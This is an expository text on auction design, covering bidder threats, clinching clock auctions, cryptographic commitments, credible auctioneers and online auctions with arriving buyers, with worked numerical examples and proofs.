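With 1,000 items, this simple auction guarantees about 1/63 of the best possible welfare, nine times what has been proven for the price-learning auction. The price-learning auction's proven guarantee can't overtake this one with fewer than about 150,000 items. But the restriction can reduce welfare, because a bidder who wants exactly two items can never get them.

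An auction can restrict what bidders can win and still use more than one round. In the two-round auction of Dobzinski and colleagues, the second round saves a great deal of communication. Two bidders with additive valuations can each win only from a separate half of the items, and each bidder's first message selects the pair of items offered to the other. With 1,000 items, each half contains 124,750 pairs, and the possible values for an item are whole numbers from 1 to 124,750. A bidder therefore needs 17 bits to announce the value that selects a pair, and one more to choose an item from the pair they are offered.

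In a one-round version, Alice would have to say in advance which item she prefers in every possible pair. That amounts to ranking all 500 items in her half, which takes more than 3,700 bits. With two rounds, she doesn't have to send this ranking, because her pair is fixed before the second round and her choice affects nobody else.

The auction is useless for selling things, because each bidder gets one item from an arbitrary pair and the other 998 stay unsold. But a practical auction can use the same order of events. The bidders first simultaneously send the messages that determine one another's options, and then each chooses from her own.

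### Selling the right to buy

Fikioris and Fotakis (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Perturbation Stable Combinatorial Auctions*, apply this order in the extended parallel second-price auction. It has two rounds:

1. All bidders simultaneously state a value for each single item. For each item, the highest bidder gains the right to buy it at the second-highest figure.
2. Each bidder buys her favourite set among the items she has the right to buy, which may be none of them.

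**Claim.** For subadditive valuations, honest play is a dominant strategy.

**Proof.** Let $r_j$ be the highest figure that Alice's rivals state for item $j$. They state their figures at the same time as she states hers, so her lying can't change them. In the second round, nobody can change her prices or her rights, so she should buy her favourite set. It remains to show that lying in the first round doesn't gain her any useful rights.

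Suppose that after some lie her most profitable purchase is the set $S$. Let $D$ be the items in $S$ that cost at least as much as they are worth to her alone, so $v(j)\le r_j$ for each $j$ in $D$. By subadditivity,

$$v(S\setminus D)-\sum_{j\in S\setminus D} r_j\;\ge\; v(S)-\sum_{j\in D}v(j)-\sum_{j\in S\setminus D} r_j\;\ge\; v(S)-\sum_{j\in S} r_j.$$

So she loses nothing by leaving out $D$. For every remaining item, her honest figure exceeds $r_j$, so honesty would also have given her the right to buy it. ∎

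The proof fails if items are worth more together. Suppose Alice values a left and a right glove at nothing apart and 10 as a pair, and her rivals state 2 for each. If she honestly states 0 for each, she gains no rights. If she states 3 for each, she buys the pair for 4 and profits by 6.

Even when truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, the auction can leave items unsold. Suppose Alice values the lamp at 6, the desk at 5 and both at 8, as before, but Bob now values the lamp at 4, the desk at 3 and both at 6.

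| Alice buys | Value | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Desk | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Alice has the higher figure for both items, so she gains the right to buy each, but she buys only one. The other stays unsold because Bob has no right to buy it. Welfare is at most 6, but it would have been 9 if each of them had received one item.

The auctioneer can't fix this by offering Bob the leftovers. Suppose Bob can buy whatever Alice leaves at a price of 1. Alice can plan to buy both items if Bob states 3 for the desk, and only the lamp if he states 2. Bob then makes nothing by being honest and 2 by lying. Whenever Alice's purchases affect what Bob can buy, she can use them to reward or punish him for his bids.

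Without the choice in the second round, the auction would consist of a separate sealed second-price auction for each item. Alice would have to take both items for 7, so she would do better to bid nothing for one of them. Fikioris and Fotakis show that truthful bidding is an ex post equilibrium of this simpler auction when valuations are submodular and 2-stable. Valuations are 2-stable if one allocation is better than all others and remains so after any one bidder's value for any one item doubles. The highest bidder for each item is then the one who should get it, and she wants it at the second-highest bid.

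In the paper's example, Alice values item $a$ at 2, item $b$ at 1 and both at 2, while Bob has the same values with the items exchanged. If both are honest in the simpler auction, each gets their preferred item for 1. If Bob instead states 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, an honest Alice wins both items and pays 2, for a profit of 0, whereas she would make 0.5 by stating 0 for $b$. The second round lets her decline $b$, so honesty is dominant again. If the bidders' true valuations are 2-stable and submodular, the two-round auction also finds the best allocation.

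For other valuations, the loss can be very large. Suppose Bob values each of 100 items at 10 and all of them at 1,000, while Alice wants only one and values any one at 11. She gains the right to buy all 100, takes one and leaves the rest. Welfare is 11, when 1,001 was possible.

### Giving some items away first

Qiu limits this loss for two submodular bidders, Alice and Bob, by giving away some of the items before the auction. A separate lottery for each item gives it to Alice or to Bob with probability 0.382 each, and puts it up for sale with probability 0.236. Alice and Bob then use the extended parallel second-price auction for the items on sale. Each states how much an item would add to the value of what they already have.

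In the example with 100 items, Alice almost certainly gets at least one for free. Another item would add nothing for her, so she states a value of 0, and Bob buys every item on sale at a price of 0. On average he gets about 62 items, and welfare is about 629 instead of 11.

With the lamp and the desk, and Bob's values of 4, 3 and 6, the possible results are as follows:

| Lottery | Probability | Welfare |
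|---|---|---|
| One item for each bidder | 0.29 | 9 |
| Both for Alice | 0.15 | 8 |
| Both for Bob | 0.15 | 6 |
| One given away, one on sale | 0.36 | 9 |
| Both on sale | 0.06 | at most 6 |

If Alice already has the lamp, for instance, the desk adds only 2 to her value. Bob states 3 and buys the desk for 2. The average welfare is about 8.2, compared with 8 if a fair coin decides who gets each item.

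Giving away every item by a fair coin flip achieves at least half of the best welfare for two submodular bidders, with no messages. Qiu proves that the combination achieves at least $(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx 0.618$. According to the paper, no earlier auction with short messages had guaranteed more than half for two submodular bidders, even in ex post equilibrium.

To derive the number, let $q$ be the probability that Alice gets a given item for free, and suppose Bob has the same probability. Let OPT be the best possible welfare and $F$ the average value of the free items to the bidders who get them. For submodular bidders, $F$ is at least $q\cdot\text{OPT}$. Let $\Delta = F-q\cdot\text{OPT}$ be the excess.

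Because honesty is dominant, an honest bidder makes at least as much as she would with any other bid. Qiu chooses a convenient one, in which she states positive figures only for items that are hers in the best allocation. Together, these figures equal what such items would add to her free ones. Her profit is then at least the value of her free items, plus her figures for the items on sale, minus the other bidder's figures for the same items. The proof estimates each part for both bidders together:

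- The free items contribute $F$.
- An item that Alice did not get for free is on sale with probability $(1-2q)/(1-q)$, and the same is true for Bob. The bidders' own figures therefore contribute at least $\frac{1-2q}{1-q}(\text{OPT}-F)$.
- The other bidder's figures cost at most $\frac{1-2q}{q}\Delta$. They can be high only if items outside his share of the best allocation are worth a lot to him, and in that case his free items are worth a lot too.

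Since payments are never negative, welfare is at least the sum of the profits. Adding up the three parts gives

$$\text{average welfare}\;\ge\;(1-q)\,\text{OPT}+\Big(\frac{q}{1-q}-\frac{1-2q}{q}\Big)\Delta.$$

A smaller $q$ improves the first term, because fewer items go to the wrong bidder for free. But if $q$ is below about 0.382, the bracket is negative, and a large $\Delta$ could eliminate the guarantee. At 0.382 the bracket is zero, and the guarantee is 0.618 of the best welfare. The auction does no better than this when both bidders are additive and each item is worth something to only one of them, since 38.2% of the items then go to the bidder who doesn't value them.

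The auctioneer gives away about three quarters of the items, so he earns no revenue from them, and the result depends heavily on luck. He also has to rely on the valuations being submodular. A bidder with free items cares only about what further items add to them, and the second-price stage is safe only if these additional values are subadditive. They always are when the valuation is submodular, but may not be when it is merely subadditive.

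Suppose Alice values any one or two of a lamp, a desk and a chair at 1, and all three at 2. This valuation is subadditive. Once she has the lamp for free, neither the desk nor the chair adds any value alone, but together they add 1. If Bob states 0.2 for each, an honest Alice states 0 for each and gains no rights. By stating 1 for each, she could buy both for 0.4 and increase her profit by 0.6.

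## Hiding bids and limiting what bidders may say later

A designer can also leave the prices and the possible allocations unchanged and limit Bob's reaction instead. Bob can react only to what he hears, and only with messages that the rules still let him send, so the designer can hide bids from him or restrict his later messages. Each method works less often than one might expect.

### Clinching units on a rising clock

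*An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) describes an auction of $M$ identical units with a single rising price clock. At each price, every bidder states how many units she wants, and this number cannot increase as the price rises. The auction ends once total demand no longer exceeds supply.

What is unusual is the payment. If a bidder's rivals together want fewer than $M$ units, she is sure to get the difference, because they cannot raise their demand again. Ausubel says that she has "clinched" these units. If bidder $j$ asks for $x_j(p)$ units at price $p$, the number that bidder $i$ has clinched by then is

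$$C_i(p)=\max\Big\{0,\;M-\sum_{j\ne i}x_j(p)\Big\},$$

and she pays for each unit the price at which she clinched it.

Ausubel's example has five licences and five bidders, who may win at most three licences each. Their values, in millions of dollars, are:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First licence | 123 | 75 | 125 | 85 | 45 |
| Second licence | 113 | 5 | 125 | 65 | 25 |
| Third licence | 103 | 3 | 49 | 7 | 5 |

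If everyone is honest, the later part of the auction runs like this:

| Price | Demand of A, B, C, D, E | New clinches |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3, 1, 2, 2, 0 | none |
| 65 | 3, 1, 2, 1, 0 | A clinches one |
| 75 | 3, 0, 2, 1, 0 | A and C clinch one each |
| 85 | 3, 0, 2, 0, 0 | A and C clinch one each |

At 65, for instance, A's rivals want only four of the five licences. In the end A pays $65+75+85=225$ for three licences and C pays $75+85=160$ for two, which are the VCG payments.

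Clinching removes A's reason to ask for fewer licences than she wants. If all winners paid the final price instead, A could end the auction at 75 by cutting her demand to two, for a profit of $236-150=86$. Holding out for the third licence would earn her only $339-255=84$. With clinching, the same cut would leave her with $236-140=96$ instead of 114, because her first two licences cost her 65 and 75 whether or not she keeps bidding for the third.

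### What the bidders may see

Whether threats can defeat honest bidding in this auction depends on what the auctioneer announces between prices. Ausubel compares three rules: bidders may see every bid, only the total demand, or only whether the auction is still open. Under all three, honest bidding is an ex post equilibrium, and it remains one from any point of the auction onwards. The third is the only rule under which he proves that honest bidding is a dominant strategy. For the other two, he describes a rival who, "for some bizarre reason", keeps up his demand until you cut yours to a certain number, and then drops out.

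Suppose two units are for sale, and the clock price starts at 1 and rises in steps of 1. Alice values a first unit at 10 and a second at 8. Bob asks for two units until he sees Alice ask for one, then asks for one himself at the next price.

| Alice's plan | What happens | Her profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two units until the price reaches 8, then one (honest) | Bob cuts at 9, and she gets one unit for 9 | 1 |
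| One unit from the start | Bob cuts at 2, and she gets one unit for 2 | 8 |

Bob also profits if she gives in, because she then cuts her demand at a price of 1 instead of 8, and he clinches his unit at that price.

Suppose that the bidders learn only whether the auction is still open. As long as Bob asks for two units, it stays open whether Alice asks for one or two, so he has to decide in advance at what price to cut his demand to one unit. If he cuts at 9, Alice makes 1 with either plan. If he cuts at 2, she makes 8 with either plan, and she earns more by bidding honestly if he later leaves while the price is below 8.

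The same reasoning proves Ausubel's theorem. When Alice's rivals can't see her bids, she can't affect their total demand at any price before the auction closes, and they can't act after that. Her $k$-th unit costs the first price at which that total has fallen to $M-k$. So she faces a fixed price list on which each unit costs at least as much as the one before. Since each unit is also worth no more to her than the one before, she should keep buying until the next unit's price exceeds its value to her, as an honest bidder does.

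The auctioneer also has to keep the clinches secret until the end. If Bob learned that he had just clinched a unit, he would know that Alice had cut her demand. When there are two bidders, publishing only the total demand also reveals Alice's demand, because Bob can subtract his own bid from the total.

If the auctioneer does publish bids, Ausubel can still defend honest bidding, but with a weaker argument. He assumes that each bidder considers every possible list of declining values for her rivals, up to some maximum. He then eliminates every plan for which some other plan never does worse and sometimes does better, and repeats this with the remaining plans until only honest bidding is left. His example with two bidders and two units takes three rounds of elimination. The first removes plans that give up a first unit too early. The second removes plans that give up a second unit too early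 once the rival is down to one, and the third removes plans that give it up too early before the rival is down to one. Alice can rely on this argument only if she trusts Bob to reason in the same way, which dominance doesn't require.

Hiding everything from bidders has drawbacks. Parkes (2006), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, explains that the main reason to hold several rounds is to save bidders the work of valuing sets they will never win, since prices show them which sets are worth considering. In Ausubel's auction with bids hidden, a bidder still hears the price but can't tell how close she is to winning. When the units' value to one bidder depends on what the others know, visible bids can also raise the seller's revenue.

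The clock auction keeps some advantages over sealed bids even when bids are hidden. Winners don't have to reveal how much more they would have paid, and a bidder with a limited budget fares better. If A could spend no more than 240, she could still buy her three licences for 225 in the clock auction. In a sealed auction, Ausubel argues, her budget would keep her from reporting that the third was worth more than 85 to her, and D would probably get it.

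### Private lines to the auctioneer

Instead of a public room, the auctioneer can use the telephone. This repairs the serial second-price auction, since Bob no longer hears Alice's bid.

But a private line hides Alice's answers only if the auctioneer's questions to Bob don't depend on them. For example, an auctioneer might sell four identical units using the halving procedure with VCG payments. Alice values successive units at 10, 9, 8 and 0. The auctioneer starts with two units for each bidder. He asks Alice what a third unit would add, and Bob what he would lose by giving up his second. Bob says 7. If Alice's number is higher, the auctioneer next asks Bob about his first unit, and if it is lower, about his third. So Bob can tell from the next question whether Alice's number was higher or lower than his.

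| Alice's claim for a third unit | Bob's next question | Bob's values by the end | Result for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | first unit | 9, 7, 7, 7 | three units for 21, profit 6 |
| 6 | third unit | 7 for the second, 0 for the third and fourth | two units for nothing, profit 19 |

The auctioneer could ask Bob both questions every time. If he did so throughout, however, he would lose the savings that made halving attractive.

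This may be why so few auctions use private lines. Dobzinski and colleagues know of only one that needs them, which comes from Bartal, Gonen and Nisan's *Incentive compatible multi unit combinatorial auctions* (2003). It sells several copies of each good to bidders who want only a few units of each. For example, there may be $k$ copies of every good and bidders who want at most one of each kind. Bidders may value sets of goods in complicated ways. The auction gets close to the best possible approximation ratio without using VCG payments. According to Dobzinski and colleagues, it can be implemented in dominant strategies if each bidder talks to the auctioneer in private, but not if all messages are public.

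They add that the bidders must then trust the auctioneer not to leak their messages, and trust that the communication line is secure. If a friend in the auctioneer's office tells Bob what Alice said, Bob can make all his threats again. Hiding bids doesn't always hurt the seller. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) studies sellers of blockchain space who can give favoured bidders a "last look" at the other bids. It finds that, under a condition on how values are distributed, a seller who can commit to a format does at least as well with sealed first-price bids.

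### An auctioneer who cheats

Privacy also makes it easier for the auctioneer to deceive the bidders. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, published two years later as *Credible Auctions*, model an auctioneer who deals with each bidder separately, as if by telephone. He may break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. In a second-price auction, he can invent a rival bid to raise the price the winner pays. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged an elderly, trusting customer his full bid on every lot.

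An auction is credible if the auctioneer does best by following his own rules. Akbarpour and Li look for auctions of one item that earn the seller the most revenue on average, assuming that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution and that only the winner pays. No such auction has all three of the properties in this table:

| Format, with the best reserve price | One round | Honest bidding is dominant | Credible |
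|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | yes | no | yes |
| Sealed second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

An auctioneer can invent bids in an ascending auction too, but without knowing how much higher the real bidder would go. If she quits, he loses the sale, and on average this risk outweighs the gain. The result assumes that the bidders know the seller's costs. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when they don't, even the best first-price auction stops being credible, while an ascending auction can still be credible.

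Ausubel's silent clock is more exposed to cheating by the auctioneer than the clock for one item. Its secrecy protects A from Bob, but it also keeps her from learning her clinches until the end. The auctioneer can then falsely tell her that she clinched all three licences at 85, and charge her 255 instead of 225. She can't check. If she expects this, she has the same incentives as in the auction where everybody pays the final price, and she should cut her demand at 75.

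### Sealed bids that a bidder may refuse to open

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. In a commit-and-reveal auction, each bidder first publishes a commitment, which is a string computed from her bid and a random number. Nobody can learn the bid from the string, and she can't later match it to a different bid. Once all the commitments are in, the bidders reveal their bids and random numbers, and everyone can check the result.

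The auction also needs a rule for unopened bids. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, first consider counting them as zero. Each bidder can then choose in the second round whether to open her bid or stay silent, and Bob can make his choice depend on Alice.

Suppose the item is worth 10 to Alice, the auction is second-price, and Bob has committed to a bid of 9. If bidders open their commitments in public, one after another, Bob can wait for Alice to go first. He opens his bid if she opens a 10, and stays silent if she opens an 11. Alice then makes 1 by being honest and 10 by lying, as in the serial auction. Without commitments Bob could reply with any bid. With them he can only open his bid or stay silent, but that choice still lets him make lying more profitable for Alice.

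Ferreira and Weinberg have the bidders send their openings to the auctioneer simultaneously, which rules out this plan. But they point out in a footnote that honesty still isn't dominant, because Bob can react to the commitments. He might commit to an enormous bid and reveal it unless he has seen the exact string produced by a bid of 5 and the random number 12. Alice would then do best to send that string. She is very unlikely to choose it by chance, so Bob would have to tell her beforehand, which makes his strategy amount to an agreement between them. Ferreira and Weinberg formally claim only that the auction is "strategyproof", which they define as ex post equilibrium.

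Ferreira and Weinberg's main concern is the auctioneer, who can commit to fake bids and then open only those that suit him. In their example, one buyer values the item at 1 or 2, each with probability 1/2, and the reserve price is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2 and opens it only if the buyer has bid 2, so he earns 1.5 on average. They therefore fine every bidder who doesn't open a committed bid, and the fine goes to the winner. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer earns nothing when he withholds the fake bid, so cheating earns him 1 on average, the same as honesty.

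For values from distributions without heavy tails, such as the uniform or the exponential, a fine equal to the reserve price is enough. But no fine works if the buyer's value exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$ for every $x\ge 1$, because the auctioneer can make his fake bids so high that he almost never has to pay the fine, yet he earns a great deal when the buyer's value is even higher.

Fines don't restore dominance, because a dominant strategy must be best even against rivals who are willing to lose money. If the winner receives the fine, Bob's threat gets worse. With a fine of 5 and bids opened publicly in turn, Alice still makes 1 by bidding honestly, but she makes 15 by bidding 11, because Bob then stays silent and she gets the item for free plus his fine.

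To make truthful bidding a dominant strategy, the designer has to take away bidders' choice of whether to open their bids. *Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing* (2024) uses commitments that others can open by running a long enough computation, and has outside solvers compete to do so. If the bidders commit simultaneously and every bid is sure to be opened, they have nothing left to decide after the first round, so the auction is a one-round auction. But forced opening is expensive. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) puts the cost of one such system, Riggs, at about 2.5 million gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation) per bid.

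Other designs only penalize bidders who don't open their bids. In *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026), Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues have bidders lock up a deposit, which they forfeit if they don't open. The design also hides who has bid, and in which auction, until the deadline, because a bidder who knows he has no competition can safely bid low. One of its stated goals is "No Free Bid Withdrawal". The word "free" matters for whether honesty is dominant, because a bidder can still withdraw by giving up the deposit. Clock auctions run by software face the same choice between forcing and penalizing at every price if they use commitments to keep bidders' answers simultaneous. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) notes that this requires either forced opening or a suitable penalty.

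### Proxies and activity rules

The designer can also let Bob hear everything but restrict his replies. The strictest way is to have him submit his whole plan at the start. In Ausubel and Milgrom's ascending proxy auction, each bidder reports her preferences to a proxy, usually a program, which then bids for her over many rounds. *Ascending Proxy Auctions* explains that the simplest version is a direct revelation mechanism, the kind of one-round auction used in the revelation principle. In that version, no bidder can react to anything that happens during the rounds.

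This removes threats, but it doesn't ensure prices that make honest reporting dominant. The ascending proxy auction matches VCG only under certain conditions on the bidders' values. When it doesn't, a bidder may gain by misreporting to her proxy even if everyone else is honest. With Ausubel's clinching rule, proxies would reproduce the sealed VCG auction, so honest reporting would be dominant. All this assumes that the instructions to the proxies are final. If Bob may edit his after watching a few rounds, he can threaten as before.

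Activity rules, which limit a bidder's later bids according to her earlier ones, are milder. Parkes says they are usually meant to stop bidders from waiting until the last rounds. Ausubel calls a bidder who does this a "snake in the grass". His rule, that a bidder's demand may never rise, also prevents some punishments. Without it, Bob could ask for one unit and raise his demand to two only if Alice refused to settle for one.

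But Bob's threat in the auction with two units obeys the activity rule, because he only ever lowers his demand. The rule stops a rival from punishing Alice by raising his demand, but he can still punish her by refusing to lower it. The rule can even help him, because Alice can't raise her demand again once she has given in.

### Answers that must fit one valuation

A stronger restriction is to reject any message that contradicts what the bidder said before. After each message, there must be at least one valuation for which an honest bidder would have sent the same messages so far. This prevents Bob from claiming to value a unit at 7 in one round and at 2 in the next.

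It doesn't prevent the threat in the halving procedure. Consider two valuations that Bob might have for the four units:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Low | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The auctioneer first asks Bob about his second unit, and the honest answer is 7 under either valuation. Bob can then answer as if he had the high valuation if Alice has been honest, and as if he had the low one if she has lied. Either way, his answers are consistent with a single valuation.

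The example also shows when the restriction would work. Suppose there are two bidders who send their first messages simultaneously, and honest play is an ex post equilibrium. Suppose also that any two valuations for which Bob would send the same first message lead to the same price list for Alice. His first message then fixes her list. If he must stay consistent with one of those valuations, he can't change the list later, and honesty gets Alice the best entry on it. Bob's high and low valuations break this condition because two units cost Alice 14 under the high valuation and nothing under the low one.

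Dobzinski and colleagues use the same observation to prove their results about communication. A bidder whose first message leaves the other bidder's charges open can use them as a threat, so his first message has to commit him to those charges. For identical units, that message has to describe nearly his whole valuation.

### Hiding names

Auctioneers often publish the bids but conceal who made them. Akbarpour and Li report that auctioneers of art and wine usually don't say who won, so that members of a bidding ring can cheat on one another without getting caught. Anonymity would have made the retaliation in the American licence auctions harder, because US West had to know which licences McLeod held to bid on them.

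However, hiding bidders' names doesn't by itself make honest bidding a dominant strategy. In the two-unit auction, Bob reacts to the number of units the other side asks for, whoever that is. In any sale with only two serious bidders, each knows who the other is anyway. With many bidders, a company can still reveal its identity through its choice of licences or the digits in its bids.

Regulators have also restricted what bidders may tell each other outside the auction. The FCC's rules for the auction that ended in 2017, which Akbarpour and Li quote, prohibited participants from communicating any applicant's bids or bidding strategies, "directly or indirectly". Akbarpour and Li add that in an Indian spectrum auction, the people in one company's war room had to sign agreements not to discuss strategy with anyone, during the sale or afterwards. Regulators can use such rules to punish a company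 that arranges a threat by telephone. But the rules don't stop bidders from making threats through ordinary bids, as long as those bids are public and the auction rules allow a rival to respond.

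## Auctions in which buyers or values arrive over time

A designer who fears threats can often use a single round instead, though this requires longer messages. This doesn't work when information arrives between rounds. A buyer who hasn't arrived yet can't submit a sealed bid, and nobody can report how well a new advertisement will perform before users have seen it.

### Buyers who come and go

In *Online Mechanisms*, Parkes (2007) imagines a seller who makes one ice-cream cone an hour. A cone melts if nobody buys it, and each buyer wants one.

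| Buyer | Present in | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | hours 1 and 2 | 100 |
| Bob | hours 1 and 2 | 80 |
| Carol | hour 2 | 60 |

Suppose the seller holds a sealed second-price auction every hour. If everyone bids honestly, Alice wins the first cone for 80 and Bob wins the second for 60. As with successive sales to a fixed set of bidders, Alice can do better by bidding 61 in the first hour. Bob then wins the first cone and she gets the second for 60, so the design fails the equilibrium check.

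The seller can keep the allocation and change the payments. Each buyer reports once, on arrival, stating her value and when she will leave. Every hour the cone goes to the buyer with the highest value among those present who don't have one yet. When a winner leaves, she pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won a cone in either hour. Alice pays 60, because anything above 60 would have beaten Carol in hour 2, and she no longer gains by waiting.

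*Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005) proves that such payments make honesty a dominant strategy if the allocation is monotone, and that no payments can if it is not. An allocation is monotone if a winning buyer would still win after reporting a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure. The proof assumes that buyers can claim to arrive later or leave earlier than they really do, but cannot claim to arrive earlier or leave later.

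**Proof that monotonicity is enough.** Fix the other buyers' reports, and let $c$ be the lowest value that wins for a given stay. If Alice claims a shorter stay, $c$ cannot fall, because any value that wins with the shorter stay also wins with the longer one. The value she reports does not affect $c$. It only decides whether she wins. By reporting her true stay and value, she faces the lowest possible $c$ and buys exactly when that is worthwhile. ∎

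The seller's rule is monotone, meaning that a buyer who loses with one report would also lose if she reported a lower value or a shorter stay. This is because a buyer has no effect on who gets the cones until she wins.

Without the ban on overstating one's stay, Alice could gain by lying. If she really had to leave after hour 1, she would have to beat Bob at once and pay 80. By claiming that she could stay for hour 2, she would pay 60 for the same cone. A seller of computing time can prevent this by holding back the results until the buyer's stated departure time, but an ice-cream seller can't. Hajiaghayi and colleagues cite a proof by Lavi and Nisan that without any such ban, no deterministic truthful auction of $K$ items can guarantee more than $1/K$ of the best welfare.

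With the restriction, the rule guarantees at least half the best possible welfare, because whenever a buyer misses a cone that she would get in the best allocation, the seller has given that cone to somebody who values it at least as much. Welfare can fall almost that low. Suppose Alice values a cone at 100 and can wait, while Bob values one at 99 and must leave after hour 1. The seller gives Alice the first cone and has no customer for the second, so welfare is 100 instead of 199. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than half, because buyers who could wait would pretend to be in a hurry.

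Monotonicity also shows how to repair auctions that set a price from early bids. Parkes considers one item and six buyers, of whom the first four to arrive value it at 6, 2, 4 and 8. If the seller watches two bids and then sells to the first newcomer who beats the higher one, the fourth buyer gets the item for 6. But the first buyer could delay her bid until the third had bid. Bids of 2 and 4 would then set the price, and she would buy for 4. In the repaired version, after watching two bids, the seller first offers the item to the highest bidder so far, if she is still there, at the second-highest bid. The first buyer then pays 2 and has no reason to delay. If many buyers arrive in random order and the seller watches the first 37% of them, the buyer with the highest value wins at least about 37% of the time.

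### What later buyers may see

The proof kept the other reports fixed, which is justified only if nobody learns anything about Alice's report before making his own. Parkes points out that with public bids, the ice-cream auction is truthful only in ex post equilibrium. Carol can plan to bid 1,000 if Alice has said 100, and 60 otherwise. Alice then pays 80 if she is honest and 60 if she says 90. (Parkes gives the honest price as 60 too, but against a bid of 1,000 Alice has no chance of the second cone, so she has to beat Bob for the first.)

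Keeping the bids secret doesn't help if Carol can see who got the first cone. She can plan to bid 1,000 if Alice got it and nothing if Bob did. If Alice honestly bids her value of 100, she wins the first cone, pays 80 and gains 20. If she bids 79 instead, Bob wins the first cone, and she gets the second for free and gains 100. The seller therefore has to hide the sales as well as the bids, which is easier when selling time on a remote computer than when selling ice cream.

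In *Prompt Mechanisms for Online Auctions*, Cole, Dobzinski and Fleischer object to another feature of this design: a winner may not learn her price until she leaves. For example, a tourist who has won a ticket to a Las Vegas show wouldn't know how much money he had left for the rest of his holiday. They design "prompt" auctions, which set the price at the time of sale, for buyers whose arrival and departure times are public. The best deterministic prompt auction guarantees half the maximum welfare. If bids are public, it is still vulnerable to threats, because a buyer who arrives later may compete for the same item after hearing Alice's bid.

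Their randomized auction also avoids threats, though they don't present it for that purpose. When a buyer arrives, a lottery assigns her to one of the items that will come up for sale during her stay. When that item comes up, everyone assigned to it bids in a sealed second-price auction. Each buyer bids in only one sale, at the same moment as her rivals, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy even if the auctioneer publishes every bid afterwards. The auction is proven to guarantee only a tenth of the best possible welfare.

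### Successive ascending auctions

Sellers usually prefer open ascending auctions to sealed reports. In *Efficiency of Sequential English Auctions with Dynamic Arrivals*, Compte, Lavi and Segev study a seller who auctions $K$ identical items one after another. Each buyer wants one item, and buyers arrive at different times and then stay to the end.

The ordinary ascending format doesn't guarantee any constant share of the maximum welfare, because bidders have to guess who will arrive later. *Efficiency Levels in Sequential Auctions with Dynamic Arrivals* (Lavi and Segev, 2008) describes two bidders at the first of two sales. One expects a high-value newcomer at the second sale, so she bids almost up to her value now. The other expects nobody new and drops out early to buy cheaply later. If the second bidder has the higher value and a high-value newcomer does arrive, the first item has gone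 to the wrong bidder. The loss can grow with more items. Suppose ten items are sold one at a time, and ten bidders value one item at 100 while nine value one at 1. If each of the ten high-value bidders expects the others to buy early and waits for the last sale, the low-value bidders win the first nine items and welfare is 109 instead of 1,000.

No deterministic auction that sets prices at the time of sale can guarantee more than half if honesty is a dominant strategy, even with only two items and public arrival times. To illustrate the argument of Compte and colleagues with numbers, suppose that some auction guaranteed 51%.

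1. Alice and Bob, who both value an item at 100, attend the first sale, and a newcomer who values one at 500 attends the second. The newcomer has to get the second item, so either Alice or Bob gets nothing. Say it is Bob.
2. If Bob claims a value of 6,000, the auctioneer must sell him the first item. Otherwise another buyer worth 6,000 might come for the second, and welfare would be 6,100 instead of 12,000.
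3. Bob's price is then at most 97. If he claimed 97 and no newcomer came, both he and Alice would have to win, and he would pay no more than 97. A bidder who really had a value of 6,000 could make the same claim, so an honest one can't be charged more.
4. The auctioneer sets that price before anyone knows whether a newcomer will come. So Bob makes at least 3 by lying and nothing by being honest.

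Compte and colleagues reach a guarantee of one half with a small change to the ascending format. The price stops rising as soon as the number of remaining bidders equals the number of unsold items. A tie-breaking rule then picks one of the remaining bidders, who wins at that price. With two items and values of 100, 80 and 60 for Alice, Bob and Carol, the first price stops at 60, when Carol leaves. If the rule picks the winner at random, the guarantee rises to $1-1/e$, or about 63%.

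They call this auction truthful in their abstract, but they prove only that honesty is an ex post equilibrium. Suppose the rule picks Bob whenever he is among the remaining bidders. Carol can plan to bid up to 99 in the second sale if Alice outlasts her in the first, and to quit at once if Alice leaves first. Alice then makes 1 if she bids honestly. If she instead drops out of the first sale at 5, Bob wins that sale and Alice gets the second item for nothing.

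A second version requires the auctioneer to observe when buyers arrive. The price rises until one bidder is left, but anyone who quits while bidders still outnumber unsold items is barred from later sales. The next sale starts at the price at which the number of bidders fell to the number of unsold items. Bidders now have no reason to quit too early, but they must still guess how long to stay after that price is reached, so truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy. The auction still achieves half of the best possible welfare as long as no bidder uses a strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another. For two items and values drawn independently from the same distribution, Compte and colleagues prove that it achieves an average of at least 71% of the best possible welfare.

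### Bidders whose values change

A bidder may also be there from the start but learn only later what an item is worth to her. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend VCG payments to this case. In each period, every bidder reports her current value and what she expects of her future values. The auctioneer makes the decision that maximizes expected welfare from then on, and each bidder pays the loss that her presence causes to the others through that decision:

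$$p_i \;=\; W_{-i}\;-\;\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(a)\;+\;\delta\, W'_{-i}(a)\Big).$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the highest expected welfare the others could have from now on without bidder $i$. If the auctioneer makes decision $a$ today, $W'_{-i}(a)$ is the same quantity tomorrow. A dollar tomorrow is worth $\delta$ dollars today.

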